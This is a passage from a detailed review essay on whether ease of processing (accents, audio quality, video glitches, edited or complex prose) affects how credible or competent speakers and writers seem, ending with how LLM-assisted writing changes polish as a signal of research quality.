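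The result called for caution even before anyone repeated the experiment. A gap of 22 points on a 100-point scale is, relative to the scale, about four times as large as the gap for heavy accents in 2010. Nearly two thirds of the 22-point gap remained after exposure. Prejudice could explain the remainder, as could difficulty that the stories had not removed. In the journal version of the study, as quoted by Barlow and colleagues, the researchers accept that both may have contributed.

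The transcription test also measures how much people understood, which is different from how easy the speech felt. Listeners who had heard only British stories transcribed just 60 percent of the words correctly. If they understood the trivia equally poorly, they often judged sentences they had only partly caught, and lower belief would then reflect poorer understanding rather than a misread feeling of effort. That is probably not the whole explanation, since someone who misses half a sentence has more reason to mark the middle of the scale than 38. But the experiment would still not isolate processing fluency.

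The test may also exaggerate how well people adapted to the accent, because its eight sentences came from the Polish-accented stories. One group had already heard those recordings, while the other had heard the same sentences only from British speakers. The estimate of 90 percent also does not establish that better understanding caused the greater belief. Listeners who like Polish speakers, for instance, might both transcribe them more carefully and believe them more.

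Barlow and colleagues found none of the original effects. Their four average belief ratings all lay between 53.20 and 54.83, whichever accent people judged and whichever they had heard first. The result stayed the same when they excluded people who had taken too long or had some experience of Polish, and when they adjusted for people who used only part of the scale. The margin of error allows for a gap of a few points, such as the one in the 2010 experiment, but not for one close to 22. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the study's only replication and records it as failed.

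It is less clear what the replication shows about the ease account, according to which exposure increases belief by making the accent easier to understand. On the transcription test, exposure did not improve comprehension. People who had heard Polish-accented stories got 50.10 words right, compared with 50.47 for those who had not. Without a difference in comprehension, the experiment could not show whether easier comprehension increases belief.

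Barlow and colleagues also argue that Polish-accented and British-accented speech did not differ in difficulty for their listeners, in which case the ease account correctly predicts equal belief. But the transcription test contained only Polish-accented sentences. It compared two groups of listeners on that accent, so it can't show whether one accent was harder to understand than the other.

The replication found no gap in belief between British and Polish-accented speakers. Its listeners transcribed 84 percent of the Polish-accented words, but the test included no British sentences for comparison. If they would have transcribed nearly every British word, the ease account predicts some gap in belief, and finding none is evidence against it. If they would have done no better with British speakers, the account predicts no gap, which agrees with the result. To tell which is true, the replication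 needed to test British sentences too, and preferably to have listeners rate how much effort each accent took.

The most puzzling difference between the studies is that listeners who had heard only British stories transcribed about 36 words in the original and about 50 in the replication, from the same recordings. Barlow and colleagues suggest that their participants may have met more accents in daily life. The original researchers recruited people through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, many of whom worked in public-sector jobs such as policing, but no one knows whether that matters. The ease account could still hold if the replication's listeners understood Polish speakers too well for any bias to appear, but the effect would then apply only to listeners who have real trouble following the speaker.

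The replication gives no better support to the stereotype account. At the end of the study, participants rated their agreement with six statements about Polish migrants, such as that they take jobs from English people. Participants with more prejudiced answers gave lower truth ratings to British-accented statements as much as to Polish-accented ones. People may hide their prejudices in a questionnaire, so this is weak evidence that prejudice played no part.

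### When an accent makes a speaker seem more truthful

In some experiments, people have believed foreign speakers more than native ones. Lorenzoni and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which people read trivia statements and a short biography that identified the speaker as native or foreign. Because everyone read the statements, they were equally easy to process in both cases. People thought them more likely to be true when they came from the foreigner. Lorenzoni and colleagues suggest that listeners make allowances for foreigners and may also credit them with knowledge the listeners lack. In experiments with real accents, this lenience could offset any credibility lost because the speech is harder to process. That would explain some null results, but there is little direct evidence that it happens.

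Goodwill towards the speaker may matter in other cases too. In *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility* (2024), German listeners found trivia statements more credible when German children said them than when German adults did. Children's speech differs from adult speech and may well take more effort to follow, but people tend to feel warmly towards children. In a separate comparison, the listeners believed foreign adults about as much as they believed the children.

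Kuyucu (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, compared the effects of processing difficulty, group stereotypes and the prestige of standard speech in one experiment. The 137 Turkish participants each heard eight people tell a short personal anecdote about the previous summer. Two speakers had a standard Istanbul accent, two had the same accent with faint noise added, two had an Eastern Anatolian accent, which Turkish listeners associate with low status, and two had an Italian accent, which they associate with higher status. Participants rated how truthful each anecdote was on a seven-point scale.

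Participants rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful than speakers with standard accents, by 0.39 points, and this was the main division in the ratings. If ease of understanding had mattered most, the Istanbul speakers would have ranked first, because participants found them easier to follow than the other three groups. They did not rank first, and the Eastern Anatolian speakers did not rank last, as they would have if the status of the speaker's group had mattered most.

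Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci (2026) attributed the result to warmth in *Compensation In Accent Perception*, presented at a psychology convention that May. The figures in Kuyucu's thesis support this only in part. A standard accent raised perceived competence by 0.31, and each point of competence raised perceived truthfulness by 0.32, which gives a gain of about 0.10. A standard accent also lowered perceived warmth by 0.25, and each point of warmth raised truthfulness by 0.40, which gives a loss of about 0.10. The two paths cancel, so together they explain none of the total effect in this analysis, a disadvantage of 0.33 for standard speakers. Something other than the measured warmth and competence must account for most of it.

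The difference may come from the individual speakers. Each of the four groups had only two speakers, and each speaker told a different story. Kuyucu had tested the scripts for believability, but a likeable voice or a vivid detail could still produce a difference of a third of a point. The finding therefore needs repeating with more speakers before anyone concludes that accents make people seem honest. It does show that an accent doesn't always make a speaker less believed, even when listeners find the speech harder to follow.

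The subject of the speech may also matter. Kuyucu cites an earlier study in which Turkish listeners found science news less plausible in an Eastern Anatolian accent than in a standard one. Listeners may judge an anecdote by whether the speaker seems sincere, and a science report by whether the speaker seems to know the subject. Someone who associates an accent with warmth but also with poor education could therefore find the speaker more believable when telling an anecdote and less believable when reporting science, which would be consistent with that stereotype.

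### Ratings of competence

There is much stronger evidence that accents lower ratings of the speaker. Most of it comes from research on hiring, where people listen to job candidates and judge how competent or employable they are. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 independent effects from 7,596 people and found that interviewers favoured candidates with a standard accent by 0.46 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen rating of a standard speaker would be higher than one of a non-standard speaker about 63 percent of the time. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) found a nearly identical difference of 0.47 from 139 effect sizes.

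*New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (Freie Universität Berlin, 2024) describes a third analysis, of 22 studies with 3,615 participants. The penalty was 0.70 standard deviations for competence, 0.51 for employability and only 0.17 for warmth. It appeared even when candidates gave identical answers, and there was no sign that professional recruiters were less prone to it than other people. The three analyses draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent results would be.

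Difficulty understanding the accent does not seem to be the main cause of bias against accented job candidates. Spence and colleagues tested difficulty against prejudice as an explanation, and found that the bias did not depend significantly on how comprehensible the candidates were. Maindidze and colleagues found the same, and reported that the bias was larger where interviewers thought non-standard speakers less competent. If difficulty contributed to the bias, an accent should matter more in jobs that require a lot of talking. Spence and colleagues found such a difference, but Maindidze and colleagues did not. The difference may also reflect a sensible concern about whether customers will understand the employee.

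However, comparisons between studies can miss an effect that appears within them. *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, the listening-effort experiment described earlier, found that the extra effort of listening to accented speech had disappeared after ten trials. As listeners understood more and worked less hard, their ratings of the speakers' competence rose. The researchers call the result preliminary and want to see it repeated with more speakers. The result suggests that ease of listening contributes to ratings of competence, although stereotypes appear to contribute more.

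People sometimes apply these stereotypes to their own group. In *To hire or not to hire*, Turkish participants rated candidates with a standard American accent as more competent than candidates who spoke English with a Turkish accent like their own. They preferred the American accent even when hiring a mathematics tutor. The prestige of standard English can explain this preference, while simple hostility to foreigners cannot.

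Lorenzoni and colleagues had different people judge the same voices, which allows a direct comparison between ratings of a speaker's competence and ratings of a statement's truth. The foreign speakers scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on competence, but statements in their voices lost only about 0.06 standard deviations in perceived truth, which is indistinguishable from zero. The hiring research is therefore not evidence that listeners disbelieve what accented speakers say.

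The effect of accents on belief is weak evidence that processing fluency affects credibility. The original gap was small and based on nine voices. The Polish study found a much larger gap, but it disappeared when other researchers used the same recordings, and several other attempts found no effect. These failures do not refute the claim that difficult speech lowers belief, because most of them did not establish that listeners found the accented speech harder to process. For speech that listeners can follow well, the best estimate of the accent penalty is close to zero.

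That estimate applies to trivia, where the speaker is usually just reading a script and has no special authority on the subject. Outside the laboratory, people often accept a claim because they think the speaker knows the subject, so an accent could lower belief indirectly by making the speaker seem less competent. The study of science news suggests this. If so, the effect would come mainly from a stereotype, and making the speech easier to understand would do little to remove it.

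## Experiments that change only the sound, picture or prose

In accent experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of listening effort from the effect of stereotypes, because the experiments compare different speakers. If one group instead hears a clear recording and another hears a degraded copy, both hear the same person with the same accent, so any stereotype about that person should cancel out of the comparison. Briefly freezing a video call, or editing a paper without changing its author's name, has the same advantage.

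The stereotypes may not cancel completely, because a tinny microphone can suggest that its owner is careless or poor. These designs also show that delivery changed the rating, but not why. A lower rating for bad sound may not be a fluency effect, because bad sound is unpleasant as well as hard to process.

### Poor sound

USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018) describes two experiments by Newman and Schwarz on how sound quality affects people's judgements of scientists. In the first, 97 people watched two conference talks from YouTube, one about engineering and one about physics, which the researchers had cut to two or three minutes. Each person saw one talk with good sound and the other with poor sound, and rated both on five-point scales. Poor sound made the talk seem worse, the speaker less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. In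 the second, another 99 people listened to Science Friday interviews with a geneticist and a physicist. Poor sound lowered these ratings too, even though the programme had introduced the scientists with their qualifications and institutions.

This design probably favours a large effect because each person heard both good and poor recordings, which made the difference more noticeable. Newman and Schwarz also describe the degraded talks as difficult to hear, so some viewers may have rated them lower because they missed words.

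Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* reports that Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) recruited more than 5,100 people online and played each of them one recording. Participants therefore could not compare clear and distorted sound. A man, a woman or a computer voice read the words of a job applicant, a possible romantic partner or someone describing a car accident. Some recordings were clear, and others had the tinny sound of a cheap computer microphone. Some participants then transcribed what they had heard, to check that the distortion had not hidden the words.

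In the first experiment, 600 people imagined hiring a senior sales manager. They heard a male applicant's 27-second statement once and rated how likely they were to hire him from 0 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). The average rating was 76.04 for the clear recording and 68.50 for the tinny one. *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) reports this effect as 0.35 standard deviations. When a computer voice read the same statement to 1,200 people, the effect on hiring ratings was 0.43. For another 1,200 people, who judged the applicant's intelligence instead, it was 0.20.

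Tinny sound lowered the ratings even when the voice was computer-generated. A listener who can tell that a computer is speaking has little reason to imagine a careless or poor applicant, so beliefs about people who own bad microphones are unlikely to be the whole cause of the lower ratings.

Walter-Terrill and colleagues interpret the results as a fluency effect, and they compare tinny speech to a hard-to-read font in their abstract (reproduced in Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear*). But tinny sound is also unpleasant, and people may think less of anything accompanied by an unpleasant sound. The finding that tinny voices seemed less romantically desirable fits that explanation at least as well. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need speech that sounds unpleasant but is easy to follow, or sounds pleasant but is hard to follow.

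Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who did not work on the study, doubts that the effect would be as simple in real hiring. She told Scientific American that applicants usually answer questions spontaneously instead of reading a statement aloud, and that employers weigh many other things when their decision has real consequences.

Barnstone repeated the hiring experiments with the original recordings and a preregistered plan, and did not find the effect. He recruited 248 people, excluded 31, and pooled the human and computer voices. Clear recordings averaged 68.44 and distorted ones 66.53. After he adjusted for the uneven mix of voices, the difference was about 3 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 3 points in favour of distorted sound to 9 points in favour of clear sound, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the original 7.5 points.

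Barnstone chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.43. If the true effect is 0.35, a study with 217 usable answers would miss it about one time in four. He also excluded 18 people for unusually poor comprehension, who may have been the listeners the distortion bothered most. But the remaining listeners in the distorted group still reported understanding slightly less than the clear group, 92 against 97 out of 100, which should have made a penalty easier to find. The replication gives some reason to expect a smaller effect than the original one, but its sample is too small to overturn a result from thousands of listeners.

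A larger and more recent experiment did find a penalty. Schütze, Biberger and Reber (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*, translated the sales manager's statement into German, wrote ten variants of it and had 27 AI-generated avatars deliver them. The 299 participants watched avatars with high, medium and low audio quality. Avatars with low-quality audio scored 6.4 points out of 100 lower than those with high-quality audio, close to the original 7.5-point difference. Medium quality made no significant difference.

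The sound therefore seems to matter only when it is quite bad. Schütze and colleagues ran the recordings through ViSQOL, a program that estimates how good speech sounds to people on a five-point scale. It gave the medium recordings 4.68, the low ones 2.13 and Walter-Terrill and colleagues' tinny applicant 2.37. A speaker with an ordinary headset would probably gain little from a studio microphone. Schütze and colleagues asked about employability but did not test comprehension, so missed words could explain part of the penalty for the worst sound.

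*Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* reports a similar effect when sound and picture get worse together. Candidates averaged 6.91 for hireability in good videos and 6.33 in poor ones, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. In one of the two experiments, participants still preferred the candidates in the good videos after the researchers explicitly warned them about the bias. Likeability ratings hardly differed, at 6.96 and 6.72, which is slight evidence against the idea that bad sound makes people dislike everything about a speaker.

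Most of these ratings are of a person, and it is less clear whether people also disbelieve individual statements in bad audio. Schütze and colleagues cite a virtual court experiment by Bild and colleagues, in which people gave a witness's evidence less weight when the audio quality was low. But Souza and Markman found that background noise did not make trivia statements less believable. Jurors have to rely on the witness, so it makes more sense for a lower opinion of the speaker to affect belief in court than in a trivia test. Background noise did affect judgments of humor in *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy?*, where people found the same joke by the same comedian less funny with the sound of a loud café behind it.

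### Glitches in video calls

Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson (2025) studied a different kind of bad connection, in which the picture or sound breaks up for a moment and then recovers. Sales executives had told them such glitches were harmless. To test this, the researchers showed people a financial adviser's sales pitch. According to Michigan Public's *Your glitchy video calls may make people mistrust you* (2025), half the viewers saw a version in which the screen froze briefly while the adviser paused between phrases, so they missed none of the pitch. These viewers were less interested in working with the adviser than those who saw the smooth version.

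In the health experiment, an actor playing a health worker talked live with 497 participants about sunscreen and, for some of them, inserted glitches into the pauses. Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) reports that 77 percent were confident in working with the health worker after a smooth call and 61 percent after a glitchy one. If the two groups were about the same size, this 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. It is equivalent to about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the effect of a tinny microphone. In another experiment, more than 3,000 people watched recorded job interviews, and glitches made them less likely to recommend the candidate.

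The researchers assigned the glitches in these experiments, so the glitches must have caused the differences. Their parole data show only a correlation. They searched the transcripts of 472 online parole hearings, held in Kentucky in 2021, for words that indicate a connection problem. Gizmodo's *Even Minor Video Call Glitches Could Cost You a Job* reports that 32.6 percent of the hearings had one. Prisoners received parole in 48 percent of those hearings and in 60 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences between the prisoners and between their crimes.

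According to Columbia Business School, where Brucks teaches, all the prisoners used the same institutional internet, so the glitches were essentially random and poorer prisoners did not have worse connections. But the transcripts record a glitch only if someone mentioned it. Longer hearings leave more time for glitches to happen and be mentioned, and boards may spend longer on doubtful cases. A sceptical board member may also be quicker to interrupt and ask for an answer again. In either case, recorded glitches would be more common in refusals without causing them. Nobody could limit the glitches to pauses, either, so some prisoners probably lost part of their answers. With about 154 glitchy hearings, the margin of error around the 12-point gap runs from about 2 to 22 points.

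In 1,645 recorded conversations between people getting to know each other, those who reported glitches liked their partners less. This result also calls for caution, because participants reported the glitches in a survey after the call, and someone who has just had an awkward conversation may remember more of them.

Brucks and colleagues attribute their results to uncanniness, an eerie feeling that something is not quite natural, though processing fluency might also seem to explain them, since a glitchy call is less smooth. The uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at figures that look almost but not entirely human, is a version of the same feeling. A video call gives the impression that the other person is in the room. A frozen face or an echoing voice breaks that impression, and the researchers think the resulting unease spreads to the viewer's opinion of the speaker.

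Their best evidence comes from calls in which viewers saw the speaker's slides instead of the speaker's face. Glitches in these calls did not seem uncanny and did not lower the ratings. If people marked speakers down because interruptions make a call harder to follow, glitches should have hurt the slide presentations too. The researchers also had people rate how uncanny ten kinds of glitch felt. These ratings predicted the harm to hiring decisions better than how disruptive the glitches seemed. Some freezes of less than a second were more unsettling than freezes of several seconds, although a longer freeze presumably makes a call harder to follow. Glitches that cut out the sound did additional harm because viewers understood less.

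This is good evidence against a simple fluency account, but it doesn't rule out fluency. A slide looks the same whether or not the picture is frozen, so viewers of a shared screen may have noticed fewer of the glitches. A face that stops mid-movement may also be hard to process as a face, and people may experience that difficulty as eeriness. The two explanations would then describe the same feeling. To separate them, researchers would have to measure felt ease and uncanniness for the same glitches and find some that affect only one.

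Most of the researchers' attempts to reduce the damage failed, but a quick joke helped somewhat. The adviser remarked that some internet connections are better than others and that this must be one of the others. This result does not settle the matter either, because the joke may have relieved the unease, but it also showed viewers where the trouble came from, which should help if they were misattributing difficulty.

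Uncanniness is a poor explanation for the audio results. A tinny recording sounds the same throughout, so nothing breaks off suddenly, and Walter-Terrill and colleagues' listeners saw no face. Bad sound and broken video may therefore lower ratings in different ways, even though the effects are about the same size.

### Language-edited papers

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) tested whether experts who judge papers for a living are also sensitive to prose. They collected 30 economics papers by doctoral students in New Zealand, and two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each. One editor improved the structure and the other polished the sentences. The students then checked that the editors had not changed the meaning.

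Thirty economists with doctorates, all of whom referee for journals, each judged five original papers and five different papers in edited form. They didn't know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. The economists rated the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher in quality, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they put their chance of accepting an original paper for a conference at 58.8 percent, and their chance of accepting an edited one was 8.4 percentage points higher. They also thought an edited paper was 4.1 percentage points more likely to appear in a good journal. These figures are uncertain because the study used only 30 papers. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations for quality, and from about 3 to 14 percentage points for conference acceptance.

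Feld and colleagues compare the effect with favouritism. They note that at one economics journal, having once been an editor's colleague raises an author's chance of getting a paper past the editor's desk by 3.7 percentage points. But that figure comes from real decisions, whereas the economists in the experiment only said what they would do.

The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, and the editors had concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction, where a hurried reader looks first. Their guideline required the abstract to state the research question, how the paper answers it and what it finds. A reader with a few minutes could therefore learn more from the edited version, and may rate it higher because they understand the contribution better rather than because of a bias. Feld and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Freeling and colleagues in which undergraduates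 understood more when abstracts were better written, and also found them more readable.

Feld and colleagues argue that quick reading is realistic because conference committees often decide from an abstract or introduction and editors reject some papers after a brief look. The effect might be much smaller in full peer review, where a referee who spends a day on a paper has time to find a contribution that the author has buried.

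The editing also changed several things that would ideally be varied separately in a fluency experiment. The editors' guideline was to use simple words, keep nouns close to their verbs and remove hedging. It listed "all else equal", "fairly" and "I would argue" as phrases that writers do not always need, but included a warning that some statements need qualifying. An edited paper was therefore likely to sound more confident, and readers may take confidence as a sign of good research. In economics, "all else equal" can also be a real condition on a claim. The students checked the changes, but even a change that leaves the results intact can make a claim sound stronger.

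The editors also corrected mistakes. Eighteen writing experts, who judged only the prose, rated the edited papers 0.67 standard deviations better for freedom from errors, the largest improvement in their ratings. Only 4 of the 22 students were native speakers of English. Correcting their grammar may have removed signs that an author was foreign, as changing a speaker's accent would, so prejudice against foreign authors could account for part of the effect. The editors left names and affiliations unchanged, but many readers would notice a missing "a" or "the" before they looked up the author.

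The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written overall, but the economists rated them only 0.20 better, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The economists also rated the research quality of the edited papers higher, by about the same amount. This would happen if readers do not judge writing and research separately, but it would also happen if clearer writing helped them see the merits of the research.

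Editing seemed to help the worse-written half of the papers more. It raised their quality rating by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the better-written half. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is plausible, since an editor can do less for a paper that is already clear.

### Prose that is too simple, and words that are too long

Armstrong (1980) reached the opposite conclusion in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*. He was inspired by an actor who, as "Dr Fox", had lectured to 55 professionals on a subject he knew nothing about. The lecture consisted of double talk and contradictions, but the audience called it clear and stimulating. Armstrong suspected that academics also admire writing they cannot understand. He wrote easier versions of the conclusions of four management papers, one of them his own, and harder versions of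 two. Thirty-two management academics rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

| Subject of the paper | Easy version | Original | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' use of several stores | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments for answering postal surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing of professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| When to leave a queue | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy versions scored lower in every case, by 0.8 points on average, or about 0.5 without the paper on queues. The difficult versions scored slightly below the originals, so the academics did not reward difficulty itself. In a later comment, *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals* (1989), Armstrong proposed that prose loses standing if it is too simple to look like science, but that extra difficulty above a certain level gains nothing. He also cited a study by Tracy and Lee in which business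 students rated harder passages as more competent.

The threshold could reconcile Armstrong's result with that of Feld and colleagues. Armstrong measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog Index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

His originals averaged about 15.5 and his easy versions about 9, so he had turned university-level prose into something a 15-year-old could read. Feld and colleagues' editors lowered a similar measure from 15.3 to 14.7, which made hard papers slightly easier to read but left them looking like economics papers. Readers may well favor such light editing and still distrust a research paper written like a school textbook.

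Feld and colleagues trust their own result more than Armstrong's because they used 30 whole papers and professional editors, while Armstrong used four extracts and rewrote them himself. They add that attitudes have changed since 1980 with the plain-language movement. The difference in methods is a strong argument, because Armstrong shortened the passages partly by cutting adjectives and adverbs, and without the rest of the paper his readers could not tell whether good evidence supported a bald conclusion.

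Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, studied writers who deliberately make their prose harder to read. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4 percent admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, Oppenheimer took extracts from applications for graduate study in English and replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a word processor's thesaurus. Seventy-one students each decided whether to admit one applicant and rated how sure they were, which gave a score from −7 (certain to reject) to 7 (certain to admit). The average score was 0.67 for the original extracts, −0.17 for those with a third of the words replaced and −2.1 for those with all of them replaced.

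Unlike most of the audio and editing studies, this one measured how hard readers found the text to understand. Students who found an extract harder were less inclined to admit its author, and adjusting for difficulty weakened the correlation between complexity and admission from −0.24 to −0.14. This is consistent with a fluency effect. But words substituted from a thesaurus often don't quite fit, so the altered essays were also worse written, and readers who noticed this were judging the writing correctly.

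Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. He again used a mechanical rule that could just as easily have damaged the text. Eighty-five students read one version or the other. They rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified text and 4.26 for the original, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Readers still rated the simplified abstract 4.9 out of 7 for difficulty, so it was probably nowhere near too simple, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Armstrong's. Another of Oppenheimer's experiments changed only the font, and readers thought the author less intelligent when the font was hard to read.

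The statistical evidence for the effect of long words is weaker than Oppenheimer's paper suggests. He reports significant effects in all three vocabulary experiments, but the standard calculation from his test results gives p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. Any one of these results could be due to chance. All three point in the same direction, which makes it more likely that needlessly long words do some harm, but the sizes of the effects are very uncertain.

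The remaining vocabulary experiment varied reputation as well as style. Thirty-nine students read a paragraph by Descartes in either a simpler or a more complex translation, and half of them learned who had written it. Among students who knew the author was Descartes, those who read the simpler translation rated his intelligence 0.9 points higher than those who read the complex one. Among students who did not know, the difference was 0.7 points. Knowing the name raised the ratings by 1.8 points with the simpler translation and 1.6 with the complex one, about twice the effect of the simpler translation.

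## Whether polish is a reliable sign of quality, and what AI writing does to it

Treating easy prose as a sign of truth is a mistake only if ease and truth are unrelated. In most experiments so far, researchers made them unrelated by choosing at random which statements to repeat or which recordings to degrade. Outside the laboratory, the two may be somewhat related. Psychologists use the term cue validity for how well a sign, such as polished prose, tracks what people take it to show.

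### When ease is evidence of truth

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people often have good reason to believe what feels easy. They take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that produces true beliefs often enough. Reber and Unkelbach set the bar at better than chance, so relying on ease passes if more than half of the statements that feel easy are true. Bayes' theorem gives that share:

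P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Suppose half of the statements a person meets are true, so P(true) is 0.5. Suppose also that 70 percent of the true statements feel easy, so P(easy | true) is 0.7, and that 50 percent of the false ones do. Out of 100 statements, 60 feel easy and 35 of those are true, so an easy statement is true with probability of about 0.58. Of the 40 that feel hard, 15 are true, which gives a probability of about 0.38. Ease is a weak cue in this example, but it is better than guessing at random.

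Now suppose a writing tool makes 90 percent of both true and false claims feel easy. Out of 100 claims, 45 are true and easy and 45 are false and easy, so the probability that an easy claim is true falls to 0.50, and ease is no longer evidence of truth. If the tool helped false claims more, so that 80 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones felt easy, the probability would be 0.47, and readers would have a slight reason to distrust easy prose. The strength of ease as evidence depends on the ratio of P(easy | true) to P(easy | false), which is 1.4 without the tool and 1 when the tool makes true and false claims equally likely to feel easy.

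Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, so the ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to P(true | easy) = P(true). Their argument then depends entirely on the premise that people encounter more true statements than false ones. They defend this premise on the grounds that speakers mostly say what they believe. They add that there is one true figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and countless false ones, so the true figure should come up more often than any other, unless a particular false one has caught on.

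The premise is plausible, but if it holds, ease adds very little. If 90 percent of the statements a person has met are true, ease cannot help to pick out the other 10 percent, and someone who believed every statement would be right as often as someone who relied on ease. Reber and Unkelbach reprint a calculation by one of their reviewers that shows the opposite case. Suppose only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true ones feel easy, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. An easy statement is then true about a quarter of the time. Ease fails the better-than-chance test, but it raises the probability that a statement is true 250-fold. Whether ease justifies belief is therefore a separate question from whether it carries information about truth, and AI writing mainly affects the second.

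### Teaching people to distrust ease

If people rely on ease of reading because it has served them well, different experience should be able to change that. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this in the colour experiment described earlier. He first trained people on plainly true or false statements. The true ones were easy to read for some participants and hard to read for others.

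Everyone then judged obscure statements, such as one about how cacti reproduce. People who had seen easy-to-read truths more often accepted easy-to-read statements, which is the usual pattern, while those who had seen hard-to-read truths more often accepted hard-to-read ones. Unkelbach also found the reversal after training people with colour and testing them with repeated statements. Later experiments cast doubt on that last result, because a reversal learned from colour did not carry over to repetition, and the link between repetition and truth proved harder to reverse.

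Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret that ease. The change may apply only in a particular setting. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of murder mysteries, whose readers learn that the obvious suspect is innocent without deciding that obvious answers are wrong everywhere. Someone could likewise learn to distrust smooth prose in job applications and still trust it in an encyclopedia.

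The training was much easier to learn from than ordinary life. Participants found out immediately which statements were true, and the colours matched the truth perfectly. People who read AI-written text seldom find out whether it was right, and its style is at best weakly related to its quality.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI writing affects a sign of quality in scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. It covers 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. Researchers who began using language models went on to post 36 to 60 percent more papers, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who did not.

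To find AI-assisted papers, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They then flagged later abstracts whose word use was similar enough to that of the rewrites. They measured complexity with a reversed Flesch Reading Ease score, so that longer sentences and longer words scored higher. Their proxy for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

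More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among papers with them. The papers with signs of AI use were also more complex on average. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, ICLR 2024, using reviewers' scores instead of publication. The reversal also appeared when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

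These results do not directly concern processing fluency, since text with a high complexity score is usually harder to read. If readers rewarded only ease, the papers written without AI help should have shown the opposite pattern. Complex prose probably worked as a sign of effort or expertise, because only someone who knew a subject well could write densely about it without making mistakes. "Polish" covers both complex prose and prose that is pleasant to read, but AI can make complex prose easy to produce without making anything easier to understand. Kusumegi and colleagues cite the language-editing experiment by Feld, Lines and Ross as earlier evidence that complexity is associated with merit, but in that experiment ratings rose when editors made papers slightly easier to read.

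The detection method is a weak point in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who had to sort single papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, used the same approach to estimate the share of AI-modified sentences in large collections of papers, and its estimates came within 3.5 percentage points of the truth in tests. For computer science abstracts, the estimate rose from 2.4 percent just before ChatGPT's release, when it should have been close to zero, to 22.5 percent in September 2024. But Liang, Zhang and colleagues designed the method for whole collections, and they describe reliably identifying single documents as an unsolved problem.

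Random sorting errors would make the two groups look more alike, so the true contrast would be larger than the measured one. Errors that are not random could exaggerate the contrast. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that authors who thoroughly revise a model's output are likely to escape detection. The flagged group therefore overrepresents authors who revised little. If those authors were also less careful in their research, flagged papers would look worse than AI-assisted papers in general. Complexity within the flagged group may also partly reflect how much of the writing an author left to the model.

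Publication is an imperfect measure of quality too. A preprint posted in May 2024 had only about a month to get published, and review takes far longer in some fields than in others, although the pattern remained when Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for month of posting and field. More importantly, the writing itself may have influenced reviewers. They may have favoured complex writing in papers written without AI help, and recognised and disliked machine-written style in the others. Either reaction would produce part of the pattern even if the research did not differ in quality.

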